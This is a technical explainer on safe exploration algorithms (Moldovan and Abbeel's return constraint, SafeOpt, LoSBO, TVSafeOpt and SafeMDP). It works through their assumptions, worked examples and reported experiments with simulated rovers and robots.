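| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

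The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious of the three constrained rovers learned more than twice as much. At *p* = 1 the rover couldn't explore at all, because the belief gives each height a normal distribution and the rover can't be completely certain of a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried a constraint of 0.98 on the average model without the penalty. This rover did as badly as the unconstrained one, as the example of the door would suggest.

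The results are good evidence that a return constraint can help exploration on terrain full of traps. They say less about whether the guarantee holds. Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure per setting for one piece of terrain, with no measure of spread, and they don't report how often the rover lost its way home, which is the thing that *p* is supposed to limit. Brunke and colleagues note that the demonstrations consist of two simulated scenarios with finitely many states and actions. Planning is also slow. At 5.9 seconds per step, 15,000 steps take about 24 hours of computing. (The SafeMDP paper, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), uses terrain at the same coordinates for its own rover experiment.)

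### Reliance on the prior belief

The guarantee averages over the agent's own belief, so it is only as reliable as that belief. Suppose the office robot is 99 per cent sure there is a lift, but there is none. Going down the stairs then passes the test at *p* = 0.98, even with the penalty, and the robot is certain to be lost. It cannot correct the mistake on the way, because it finds out about the lift only at the bottom.

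Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) point out in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* that Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, unlike some alternatives, doesn't need a ready-made safe controller to fall back on, but still relies on beliefs about the system. Relying on beliefs is better than assuming ergodicity, since a belief can allow for traps.

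In the Mars simulation, the prior was unusually good because its expected heights were a smoothed version of the HiRISE measurements for the same terrain. The model also specified exactly which slopes the rover could climb, information that would not be available for a real rover on loose sand.

The belief treated the heights of different squares as independent. The bound holds however the uncertainties are correlated, but with this belief the rover couldn't use an error in one square to learn about the next. If the survey had misjudged a whole hillside, the rover would have had to find this out square by square.

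Very different risks can also satisfy the constraint, because it applies only to an average. Suppose an agency sends 100 identical rovers to the same terrain with *p* = 0.98. If each rover has its own 2 per cent chance of getting stuck, the agency should expect to lose two. If instead the rovers' shared picture of the terrain has a 2 per cent chance of being fatally wrong, the agency will lose either none or all of them.

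Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, address this for a related measure, the risk of entering an unsafe state within a given number of steps. They estimate the mean and variance of the risk under the agent's belief, then use them to calculate an upper bound on the risk that holds with a chosen confidence. If the mean is 0.02, the standard deviation 0.03 and the confidence 90 per cent, the bound is 0.02 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.11. An agent that considers only the mean would accept the action as a 2 per cent risk. The mean and variance are approximations, so this isn't a strict guarantee either.

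### How the risk builds up

The definition applies to a single plan, but the agent makes a new plan after every step. In the paper's pseudocode, each round begins by setting *s₀* to the current state, so the return target is the agent's state when it plans, not its original starting state. Mitta and colleagues also describe the method as ensuring that the agent can always return to its current state.

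This is harmless if every return is certain. In the 2011 workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel set the bound to 1 and count a move as safe only if the known map contains a guaranteed way back to the square the agent has just left. If the agent can get back from each square to the one before, it can get back to the start, however many moves it has made.

When *p* is below 1, the risks compound. Suppose a corridor has 50 doors, each with a known 2 per cent chance of locking for good after the robot passes. A plan to go through the next door has a 0.98 probability of allowing a return to the robot's current position, so the rule allows it, and it allows each later door for the same reason. After 50 doors, the probability that the way back to the dock is still open is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If the rule had always required a return to the dock, it would have rejected a plan to go through even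 two doors, because the return probability would have been 0.98², or about 0.96.

Keeping home at the dock would not be enough to limit the total risk, though. If the robot tries each door after passing it and finds that it still opens, the way back is certain again, and the next plan may take a new 2 per cent risk. The chance that none of the 50 doors locks is still 0.36. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent, the robot would have to spread it over all the doors, for example by requiring a return probability of at least 0.9996 at each one. For 15,000 equally risky steps, the requirement would be about 0.9999987 per step. Moldovan and Abbeel report no results for required return probabilities between 0.98, where the rover explored a little, and 1, where it couldn't explore at all, so it is unclear how much a rover could learn under such a rule.

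The figure of 0.36 is a worst case. Many steps cross ground from which the agent knows a reliable way back, and these use up little or none of the allowance. The penalty also makes the agent more cautious than *p* requires. The rover at *p* = 0.98 quite possibly kept a good chance of getting back to its starting point for the whole run, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The random recall time also weakens the guarantee. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a helicopter that can land safely with probability *p* whenever somebody decides to end the experiment, but their definition guarantees this only on average over recall times. With γ = 0.999, as in the Mars experiment, the recall comes before step 4,000 with probability 0.98. A plan that is harmless until step 4,000 and then certain to wreck the rover therefore counts as safe at *p* = 0.98. Replanning helps, because the wreck counts for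 more in each new plan as it gets closer. The method also works with a fixed recall time, which suits a mission of known length.

### The remaining 2 per cent

Even if none of these problems arises and the agent returns with probability 0.98, whether that is acceptable depends on what happens in the other 2 per cent of cases. Someone who practises with cheap model helicopters can expect to lose about one in 50, and can weigh its cost against what they learn from the flights. A space agency with one rover has no long series of missions over which to average such losses. Moldovan's Berkeley thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a related point about rewards: when the agent can't restart and everything depends on a single run, the expected return is no longer an appropriate objective, because the law of large numbers doesn't apply.

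A separate constraint on the probability of return at least stops the agent from trading its survival for a large enough exploration bonus. But the user still has to choose *p* without guidance from the method. In the Mars experiment, lowering *p* from 0.98 to 0.90 increased the entropy reduction by 65 per cent and allowed five times the risk of losing the rover. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the rover and the map, which the calculation doesn't include.

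The definition also treats all failures to return as equally bad and all returns as equally good. A robot that runs out of power in a side room counts the same as one that falls on somebody. As with resets, damage the robot does on the way counts only if the description of the home state includes it. The definition sets no time limit, so a return that takes a year counts the same as one that takes a minute.

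Moldovan and Abbeel list further constraints that fit the same framework. The user can require the agent to be able to return within a fixed number of steps, to keep its expected reward above a minimum, or to keep the probability of leaving a predefined safe set below a limit. The user can combine these constraints and set a separate level for each.

The agent can also be required to return to any state in a safe set instead of a single home state. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Prajapat and colleagues used model predictive control in 2025 to ensure that the agent can always return to such a set. This method plans a short way ahead and replans at each step. In the 2011 workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel suggest that experienced pilots could specify a safe set for a robot helicopter, as ranges of position, speed and tilt within which the helicopter would land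 safely if its controls were shut down.

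## SafeOpt and the known safe seed

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent moves through a world and must remain able to return to where it started. An engineer tuning a robot's controller has a simpler problem. She picks a setting, runs the robot, sees how well it did, and picks another. A doctor adjusting the current in a spinal implant works the same way. In both cases, some settings do harm, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

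Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced this problem and an algorithm for it, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They acknowledge that Moldovan and Abbeel's problem is more general, but point out that it doesn't always have a safe policy and that Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm has no proof of convergence. They prove both safety and convergence for their own, narrower problem.

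An unknown safety function *r* assigns a value to each setting, and the agent must test only settings where *r* is at least a threshold *h*. In the basic version of SafeOpt, *r* also measures success, so the agent looks for the setting where *r* is highest. It starts from a safe seed, a set of settings already known to be safe, and its measurements of *r* are noisy.

### Predictions with error bars

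SafeOpt models *r* with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an error bar for every setting, tested or not. The user supplies a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of *r* at two settings are correlated. With the usual kernels, this correlation falls as the settings get farther apart, so a measurement mainly changes the predictions for nearby settings.

For example, suppose the prediction before any tests is 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent then measures 1.2 at one setting, without noise. At a neighbouring setting whose correlation with the first is 0.8, the prediction rises to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. At a distant setting with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction rises only to 0.12 and the standard deviation is still 0.995.

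With many noisy measurements, the prediction μ and the standard deviation σ at a setting *x* are

μ(*x*) = **k**ᵀ (**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹ **y**

σ(*x*)² = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ (**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹ **k**

Here **y** lists the measurements, **K** contains the kernel's values between the tested settings, **k** contains its values between *x* and those settings, **I** is the identity matrix and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. SafeOpt uses μ and σ to form an interval, μ(*x*) ± √β · σ(*x*), which should contain the true *r*(*x*). Much of the guarantee depends on β, which controls the interval's width.

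### How SafeOpt chooses a test

In each round, SafeOpt goes through four steps:

1. It computes the new interval for each setting and keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals, so no interval ever widens. Call the lower end ℓ(*x*) and the upper end *u*(*x*).
2. It certifies settings with the Lipschitz rule. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the most that *r* can change per unit of distance. If *x* is already certified, *r* at another setting *x′* must be at least ℓ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *d* is the distance. SafeOpt certifies *x′* if this number is at least *h*.
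3. It picks out the certified settings that are worth testing. Maximizers are those that might be the best, because their upper end is at least as high as every certified setting's lower end. Expanders are those that might enlarge the certified-safe set: if *r*(*x*) turned out to be as high as *u*(*x*), the Lipschitz rule would certify something new.
4. It tests the maximizer or expander with the widest interval.

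Expanders matter because reaching better settings may require testing poor ones first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper confidence bound. They used 100 random functions, 100 safe seeds for each, and 100 tests per run. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored settings at the edge of the certified-safe set with values just above the threshold. SafeOpt tested those settings and found better ones on average. Both rarely tested unsafe settings, while an algorithm without the safety rule often did.

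The SafeOpt paper also tests the algorithm on recorded data. In one experiment, it had to recommend films that a user would not dislike. In another, it chose electrode positions for rats with spinal injuries, using measurements from 351 past stimulations. SafeOpt again made few unsafe choices, though no user or animal was exposed to them.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that first tests only expanders until the certified-safe set stops growing, then looks for the best setting inside that set. StageOpt also allows safety and success to be measured by different functions, which suits a trial where doctors first ask a patient only about comfort. In clinical experiments on spinal stimulation, it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy.

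### Seven settings in a row

The limits of the Lipschitz rule are easiest to see without noise. Take seven settings, one unit apart, with these values:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The safety threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 0.5, and the seed is setting 1, where the agent measures 1.2. The value must then be at least 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 at setting 2 and at least 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 at setting 3, so SafeOpt certifies both. At setting 4 it could be as low as −0.3, so SafeOpt cannot certify that setting from this measurement.

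Testing setting 2 gives 0.9 and testing setting 3 gives 0.4, but each result guarantees only −0.1 at setting 4. SafeOpt can't certify any more settings, so it reports setting 1 as the best. Setting 7 is better and also safe, but SafeOpt never reaches it because it lies beyond the one unsafe setting.

SafeOpt would stop in the same place even if setting 4 were safe, with a value of, say, 0.1, because the measurement at setting 3 would still allow a value of −0.1. No other choice of tests would help an agent that relies only on the Lipschitz rule. GoSafe and SEE, which come later, cross such gaps by using further assumptions.

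### The theorem and its assumptions

Since the best setting may be out of reach, Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best setting that it could ever certify. Suppose the agent can learn *r* to within an error ε at every certified setting. One application of the Lipschitz rule then enlarges a set *S* to

*R*_ε(*S*) = *S* ∪ { *x* : *r*(*x′*) − ε − *L* · *d*(*x′*, *x*) ≥ *h* for some *x′* in *S* }

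Starting from the seed and applying this until the set stops changing gives the safely reachable set. In the example, it consists of settings 1 to 3 for both ε = 0 and ε = 0.1.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, both that every setting SafeOpt tests has *r* ≥ *h* and that, after a finite number of tests *t*\*, the certified setting with the highest lower confidence bound has a value within ε of the best in the safely reachable set.

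SafeOpt is safe if the seed is safe and all the intervals contain the true values, because the Lipschitz rule then can't certify an unsafe setting from a safe one. It converges because, while the certified-safe set isn't growing, SafeOpt keeps testing the most uncertain expanders and maximizers, which shrinks their intervals. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next test enlarges the set or SafeOpt has already certified everything that is safely reachable. The set can grow only finitely many times because there are finitely many settings.

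The proof relies on all of the following:

- The seed is not empty, and every setting in it really is safe.
- The number of settings is finite.
- *r* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the user knows *L*.
- *r* is compatible with the chosen kernel, and the user knows an upper bound *B* on the square of its norm, a measure of how large and how rough it is.
- The noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier tests, and never exceeds a known limit.
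- *r* stays the same throughout.
- A test has no effect on later tests.

The last two are easy to miss because they come from how Sui and colleagues set up the problem, not from the theorem's list of conditions.

### Who certifies the seed

SafeOpt cannot find a first safe setting on its own. Its model starts with a prediction of 0 and a wide error bar everywhere, which gives no evidence that any particular setting is safe. If the seed is empty, the Lipschitz rule has no safe setting to extend from, so the certified-safe set stays empty.

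Someone must therefore establish that the seed is safe before SafeOpt runs. In medicine, the seed might be a set of well-studied therapies, and in engineering, it might be a controller that already works, even if badly. This requirement is often reasonable, but the theorem doesn't cover how people find the seed. If an engineer found her working controller by trial and error, the dangerous part of the exploration happened before SafeOpt began.

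A seed that contains an unsafe setting is worse than an empty seed. Sui and colleagues describe the seed as containing "at least one safe decision", but their theorem requires every setting in it to be safe. SafeOpt starts by fixing the lower end of each seed setting's interval at the safety threshold *h*, and it never lowers a lower end. If *h* is 0 and the true value at a seed setting is −0.3, SafeOpt may test that setting in the first round, and no measurement can make it withdraw the setting's safety certificate. An exact measurement of −0.3 would contradict the interval and leave it empty.

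A badly placed safe seed also reduces performance. Starting from setting 7, SafeOpt would have certified settings 5 and 6 and found the best value, 1.4. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies the approach to mobile networks, warns that a poorly chosen seed can confine the search to the first safe region. With both settings 1 and 7 in the seed, SafeOpt would explore both sides of the gap, but someone would already have to know that setting 7 is safe.

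Recent papers that relax SafeOpt's other conditions tend to keep the requirement of a known safe seed. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) starts from a non-empty set of settings that the user knows to be safe, as does *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025).

### How wide the error bars have to be

The safety proof needs every interval to contain the true value, at every setting and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. Sui and colleagues take their formula for the width from earlier work on Gaussian processes:

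β = 2*B* + 300 · γ · log³(*t*/δ)

Here *t* is the round and γ is the most information that *t* tests could provide about *r*. γ is larger for more complicated kernels. With *B* = 1, γ = 10, *t* = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 1.3 million, so the interval extends √β, or about 1,150, standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

An interval this wide makes SafeOpt almost useless. In the seven-setting example, SafeOpt can certify setting 2 only when the lower end of the interval at setting 1 reaches 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ stays at 10, that takes about 219,000 measurements of setting 1. With intervals of two standard deviations on each side, one typical measurement would be enough. The convergence guarantee is even weaker. For ε = 0.1, the published formula for *t*\* gives about 560 billion tests to explore three settings.

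Later formulas are much tighter. StageOpt's interval extends

*B* + *s* · √( 2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)) )

standard deviations on each side, where *B* now bounds the norm itself. For the same numbers and *s* = 1, this comes to 6.3. But γ is hard to compute, and practitioners have mostly ignored the formulas. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, list published implementations that use a fixed 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations, and say that they know of none that uses a width backed by theory. They infer that even the original SafeOpt experiments used some rule of thumb, although the paper doesn't give the details.

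Fixing β is also common where safety isn't at stake. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), which reviews 110 papers with hardware experiments, reports that people usually do this because the theoretical values can lead to too much exploration. A poor choice of β wastes some tests in ordinary tuning, but it is more serious in SafeOpt, where only the confidence interval keeps the agent away from harmful settings. Adjusting the interval by trial and error therefore risks the harm it should prevent.

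To measure how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10, and ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each. One version, Real-β-SafeOpt, uses a more recent formula that can be computed directly from the data. It still needs a bound on the norm, so they ran it at δ = 0.01 with a bound that was too low, one that was correct and one that was too high.

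| Version | Never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe test | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed width of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
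| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The fixed width failed badly on some functions, even though they were smooth and one-dimensional and SafeOpt had the right kernel. With the correct bound, SafeOpt ran no unsafe tests, but almost a third of the runs made no progress.

In the second row, an average of 0.859 per cent of runs included an unsafe test, which is less than the 1 per cent that δ allows. But the theorem is supposed to hold for whichever function the user has, and a user with the worst of these functions would have faced a 13 per cent risk of an unsafe test.

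### Nobody knows the norm

Even a good formula for β therefore depends on *B*. The norm is large when *r* changes sharply between settings that the kernel treats as similar. For example, if two settings have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a prior standard deviation of 1, a function with the value 0.5 at both can have a norm as low as 0.51, but a function that drops from 0.5 to −0.5 must have a norm of at least 2.24. So the user can't bound the norm without assuming a limit on how sharply *r* drops at untested settings.

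Fiedler and colleagues argue that no one can currently derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge in any realistic case. Choosing a cautious value doesn't solve the problem, because the user can't tell which values are cautious, and doubling the correct bound stopped most runs from starting.

The kernel can also be wrong. When they set its length scale, the distance over which values stay correlated, to four times the correct value, Real-β-SafeOpt again made unsafe tests. (The paper reports these in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. Both figures can't be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case.)

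Their remedy, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing tests but no longer uses it to certify anything. The user supplies *L* and a limit *E* on the size of the noise. If a test of *x* returns *y*, the true value is at least *y* − *E*, so LoSBO certifies any *x′* for which

*y* − *E* − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*

Suppose *E* = 0.1 in the seven-setting example and the first measurement is 1.1. The true value is then at least 1.0, which is just enough to certify setting 3. If *L*, *E* and the seed are correct, LoSBO is certain never to test an unsafe setting. A bad kernel or β can make it choose less useful tests, but not unsafe ones.

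SafeOpt's convergence proof doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO would fail to explore some unusual functions properly, although they didn't encounter any. They also chose *L* using knowledge of the test functions, so the zeros in the table are results for a case where the assumption is true.

A user may not know *L*. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or from an accurate simulation. Engineers at least understand this quantity, which measures how sensitive the machine is to a change of setting. Estimating it from the tests themselves is dangerous. In the seven-setting example, the first two values differ by 0.3. An agent that used 0.3 as its *L* would conclude that setting 4 is worth at least 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 and test it, although its true value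 is −0.1.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm instead. They generate random functions that fit the measurements so far, compute their norms, and take one of the largest as the bound. With 64 random functions, their theorem gives 99 per cent confidence that the bound is high enough with probability 0.9. If the intervals have a δ of 0.05, the probability that every test is safe is then at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. But the user chooses how to generate the random functions, including how large their coefficients can be, so a bad guess about *r* can still produce a bound that is too low.

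Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, acknowledge that statistical estimates of this kind give up the worst-case guarantee. The estimates hold on average over the functions that might have occurred, and Fiedler and colleagues' second row shows how much an average can hide. The 2026 method does not use a norm. It generates random functions consistent with the data and uses the highest and lowest of them at each setting as the ends of the interval. This also works for functions with sudden jumps, provided that the user's random functions have such jumps too. In an experiment on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, the method tuned the controller over 20 rounds without violating a constraint. This result on hardware is encouraging, but a single 20-round experiment is weak evidence about rare failures.

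Another option is to adjust the width as the tests come in. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) recalculates β after each test by comparing the violations so far with a target rate. This is sensible where a few violations are tolerable, but the correction comes too late if the first violation would destroy the machine.

### When a safe setting stops being safe

SafeOpt never withdraws a certificate. This makes sense if *r* is fixed, but machines wear out and working conditions change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the safe region moves and the original seed becomes unsafe, but SafeOpt continues to treat it as safe.

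The TVSafeOpt algorithm also requires a known limit on how much *r* can change at any setting from one step to the next. It widens old intervals by this amount at every step and subtracts it again as a margin when certifying settings. In the seven-setting example, suppose the limit is 0.1 and the agent has measured 1.2 at setting 1. If it then stopped testing, even this seed would lose its certificate after a dozen steps. The certified-safe set can therefore shrink. If it becomes empty, TVSafeOpt stops, and the user has to decide what to do with a machine that has no setting known to be safe.

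The theorem's safety guarantee still holds in this version. Li and colleagues prove convergence only for periods in which *r* has stopped changing, and they compare the result with a smaller reachable set that allows for the earlier changes.

Li and colleagues also tested TVSafeOpt in a simulation of three gas compressors with changing demand and gradual wear. Its certified-safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but covered 40 per cent less of the truly safe region, and its cumulative regret was 74.9 per cent higher. Some unsafe settings remained despite the guarantee, which depends on Lipschitz constants that they say are difficult to estimate in practice. They also offer a version that relies on the Gaussian process alone.

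### The hidden reset

TVSafeOpt handles changes that happen regardless of what the agent does, as long as they are slow enough. SafeOpt cannot represent changes that the agent causes. Sui and colleagues say they study problems "where decisions do not cause state transitions", so the system's state in each test does not depend on earlier tests.

In practice, someone has to ensure that earlier evaluations don't affect later ones, just as someone has to reset the system in episodic learning. The doctor, for example, has to wait until the effects of the last stimulation have worn off. SafeOpt needs no return condition because its mathematical formulation has no states, which also makes this kind of help harder to notice than an ordinary reset.

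The assumption applies even after a failure. In one version of the film and spinal experiments, Sui and colleagues let the algorithms continue after an unsafe choice, which then counted as one low measurement among many. A robot that has broken its arm can't continue as if it had only recorded a low measurement.

Without the reset, a setting can be safe in SafeOpt's sense and still be a trap. Suppose the seven settings are places along a floor, and a robot has to drive from one to the next. Between places 2 and 3 there is a step that it can roll down but not climb. The robot measures 1.2 at place 1, and the Lipschitz rule certifies place 3 as safe. The robot goes there and finds a value of 0.4, which is above the threshold. But it can't get back to place 1, and the only way onward is through place 4, which is unsafe. It has to stay at 0.4 for good, when it could have stayed at 1.2.

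The same rule would also let the robot head for a certified place without checking whether the states along the way are safe. SafeMDP, which extends SafeOpt's approach to agents that move from state to state, therefore certifies a new state only if the agent can safely reach it and return.

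## SafeMDP and the safe way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced SafeMDP in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* for agents that have to travel between measurements.

The agent moves in a deterministic MDP with finitely many states and knows from the start that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *f*(*s*, *a*). It doesn't know the safety function *r*, and it has to visit a state to measure *r* there. Every state it enters must have *r* ≥ *h*, including those it only crosses on the way to a measurement. The aim is to explore as many safe states as possible, so there is no separate reward to maximise.

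As in SafeOpt, a Gaussian process gives an interval for *r* at every state, and *r* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance.

### Three conditions on a new state

Let *P* be the permitted set, the states that the agent may currently visit. *P* starts as the safe seed. A new state must meet three conditions to join *P*, and Turchetta and colleagues write each condition as an operator, a rule that turns one set of states into another.

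The new state must be safe. The set *R*^safe(*P*) consists of *P* and the states that SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule certifies as safe from those in *P* when the agent knows *r* to within an error ε.

The agent must also be able to get there. The states within one action of *P* are

*R*^reach(*P*) = *P* ∪ { *s* : *f*(*s′*, *a*) = *s* for some *s′* in *P* and some action *a* }

Finally, it must be able to get back. If *C* is a set of safe states, those that lead back to *P* in at most one action are

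*R*^ret(*C*, *P*) = *P* ∪ { *s* in *C* : *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *P* for some action *a* }

Returning may take several actions, so SafeMDP applies the return operator repeatedly until it adds no new states. The resulting set, written *R̄*^ret(*C*, *P*), contains exactly the states from which some sequence of actions leads to *P* through states in *C* alone. In an MDP with *N* states, such a sequence needs at most *N* actions.

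One round of expansion keeps the states that meet all three conditions:

*R*_ε(*P*) = *R*^safe(*P*) ∩ *R*^reach(*P*) ∩ *R̄*^ret( *R*^safe(*P*), *P* )

Repeating this from the seed *S₀* until the set stops growing gives the safely reachable set, *R̄*_ε(*S₀*). SafeOpt uses the same name, but this definition also accounts for travel.

A conference reviewer of *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* asked why the agent needs a way back if it is always in a safe state. If the agent has to move at every step, it needs the return condition for safety, because a safe state's exits may all lead to unsafe states. If the agent can stand still, it can stay in such a state safely but will never explore anything else, so the return condition preserves its ability to keep learning. The condition also excludes harmless one-way moves, which is why GoSafe and SEE relax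 it.

### The seven places with a one-way step

The robot is again on the line of seven places, with the one-way step down from place 2 to place 3. The threshold is still 0, the Lipschitz constant is still 0.5, and the measurements have no noise. The robot starts at place 1 and can move only between neighbouring places.

The first measurement, 1.2, certifies places 2 and 3. Place 2 is one move away and has a move back, so it joins the permitted set. The robot drives there and measures 0.9, which gives the following picture:

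| Place | Lowest possible value | One move from places 1 and 2? | Safe way back? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | −0.1 | no | no | no |

Place 3 is well above the threshold, but the only move out of it leads to place 4, which the robot can't certify as safe. SafeMDP therefore ends up permitting only places 1 and 2. The robot doesn't have to return by the route it took out, so adding a one-way ramp from place 3 to place 1 would make place 3 permitted.

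The return condition can also rule out safe journeys. Suppose six places form a ring, one unit apart, with a value of 1 everywhere, and the robot can travel only clockwise. Measuring 1 at its starting place certifies everything up to two units away in either direction. The place on the far side, three units away, could have a value as low as −0.5. Every way back passes through that place, so the robot can never leave its starting place, even though a full lap would be safe. If it could travel in both directions, it would take one step, measure 1 there, certify the far side and then explore the whole ring.

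### What the algorithm does in each round

SafeMDP repeats five steps:

1. It updates the interval for every state, as SafeOpt does.
2. It certifies states with the Lipschitz rule, starting from the permitted states.
3. It permits each certified state that is at most one action away from the previous permitted set and has a way back to it through certified states.
4. Among the permitted states, it picks the expander with the widest interval.
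5. It travels there by the shortest route through certified states, and measures *r*.

The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left or when all their intervals are narrower than ε. (The paper's prose confines the routes in step 5 to permitted states, but the pseudocode allows all certified states. The pseudocode must be right: on a one-way ring, the route home can pass through states that are certified but not yet permitted.)

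Step 4 does not account for travel distance. Turchetta and colleagues accept that a robot may therefore drive far between measurements, and one reviewer worried that it might shuttle between two distant ends of its territory.

Safety sometimes depends on the action as well as the state. For example, a slope may be safe to drive down but not up. SafeMDP handles this by adding an extra state for each action, between the state where the agent takes the action and the state where the agent arrives. The value of *r* at the extra state then represents the safety of the action, and the algorithm needs no other change.

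### The theorem and the route home

Theorem 1 makes the same assumptions as SafeOpt, including a known *L*, a known bound on the norm of *r*, and intervals of very large theoretical width. It adds one condition, that any two states in the seed must be connected by a path that stays inside the seed. A single-state seed meets this condition.

The theorem makes two promises, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The value of *r* is at least *h* at every state along the agent's whole path. And after at most *t*\* measurements, the permitted set contains everything in *R̄*_ε(*S₀*) and nothing outside *R̄*₀(*S₀*). Here *t*\* is the smallest whole number for which

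*t*\* / (β · γ) ≥ 8 · |*R̄*₀(*S₀*)| / ( ε² · log(1 + 1/σ²) )

where σ describes the noise, |*R̄*₀(*S₀*)| is the number of states in the set, and β and γ have the same meaning as in SafeOpt. SafeOpt's bound has almost the same form, so this one is just as loose. It also counts only measurements. The agent may need many moves to reach each one.

The failure probability δ covers the entire run, however many moves the agent makes. In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, by contrast, each new plan can bring a new risk of being stranded. SafeMDP avoids this because its moves are deterministic, so it can fail only if an interval misses the true value of *r*. The theoretical β makes the intervals wide enough that the probability of a miss at any state in any round is at most δ.

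Turchetta and colleagues first show that every certified state is safe as long as the intervals hold, using the same argument as for SafeOpt. They must then show that the agent can always reach its next target without leaving the certified states, a step the SafeOpt proof doesn't need. They do this in Lemma 2, which states that the agent can get from any permitted state to any other permitted state through certified states.

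The proof works backwards to the seed. If the agent may visit a state *s* after round 3, step 3 of the algorithm guarantees a route through certified states from *s* to the set permitted after round 2. The same condition, applied to the earlier rounds, extends this route to the set permitted after round 1 and then to the seed. The whole route stays certified because SafeMDP never withdraws a certificate. The agent can also travel outwards from the seed, since each permitted state can be reached in one action from the previous round's permitted set. So to get from *s* to another permitted state *s′*, the agent can go back to the seed, cross it, and go out again to *s′*. In practice there is usually a shorter route, but the proof only has to show that one exists.

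SafeMDP needs the seed itself to be connected. SafeOpt could start with both ends of the seven-place line in its seed and explore from each, but SafeMDP might well choose place 7 as the next target for a robot at place 1, which can't get there without crossing the unsafe place 4.

The proof also requires *f* to be known and deterministic. The agent has to check for a way back before it makes a move, so it must know where actions lead in states it has never visited. If it didn't know about the step, it would discover that it can't climb back only after reaching place 3. Determinism ensures that a planned sequence of actions takes the agent through exactly the states it expects. If each action had an independent 1 per cent chance of sending the agent somewhere else, a route home of 50 actions would go as planned only about 61 per cent of the time, and δ would no longer describe the risk.

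### A rover beside a crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on Moldovan and Abbeel's task of exploring Mars with a simulated rover. They used an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into squares one metre wide instead of the original 20. The rover starts on fairly flat ground. One corner has a hill it can't climb, and another has a crater it can enter but not leave.

The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the threshold allows only 25, so a climb of more than 0.47 metres from one square to the next counts as unsafe. In the known dynamics, Mars is flat and the rover can move from any square to its neighbours. Only *r*, the height the rover loses in a move, carries information about cliffs. A drop therefore always satisfies the safety condition, however deep, but the rover stays out of the crater because it can't certify the climb back.

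Each version of the algorithm ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe action.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| No return condition | Soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target |
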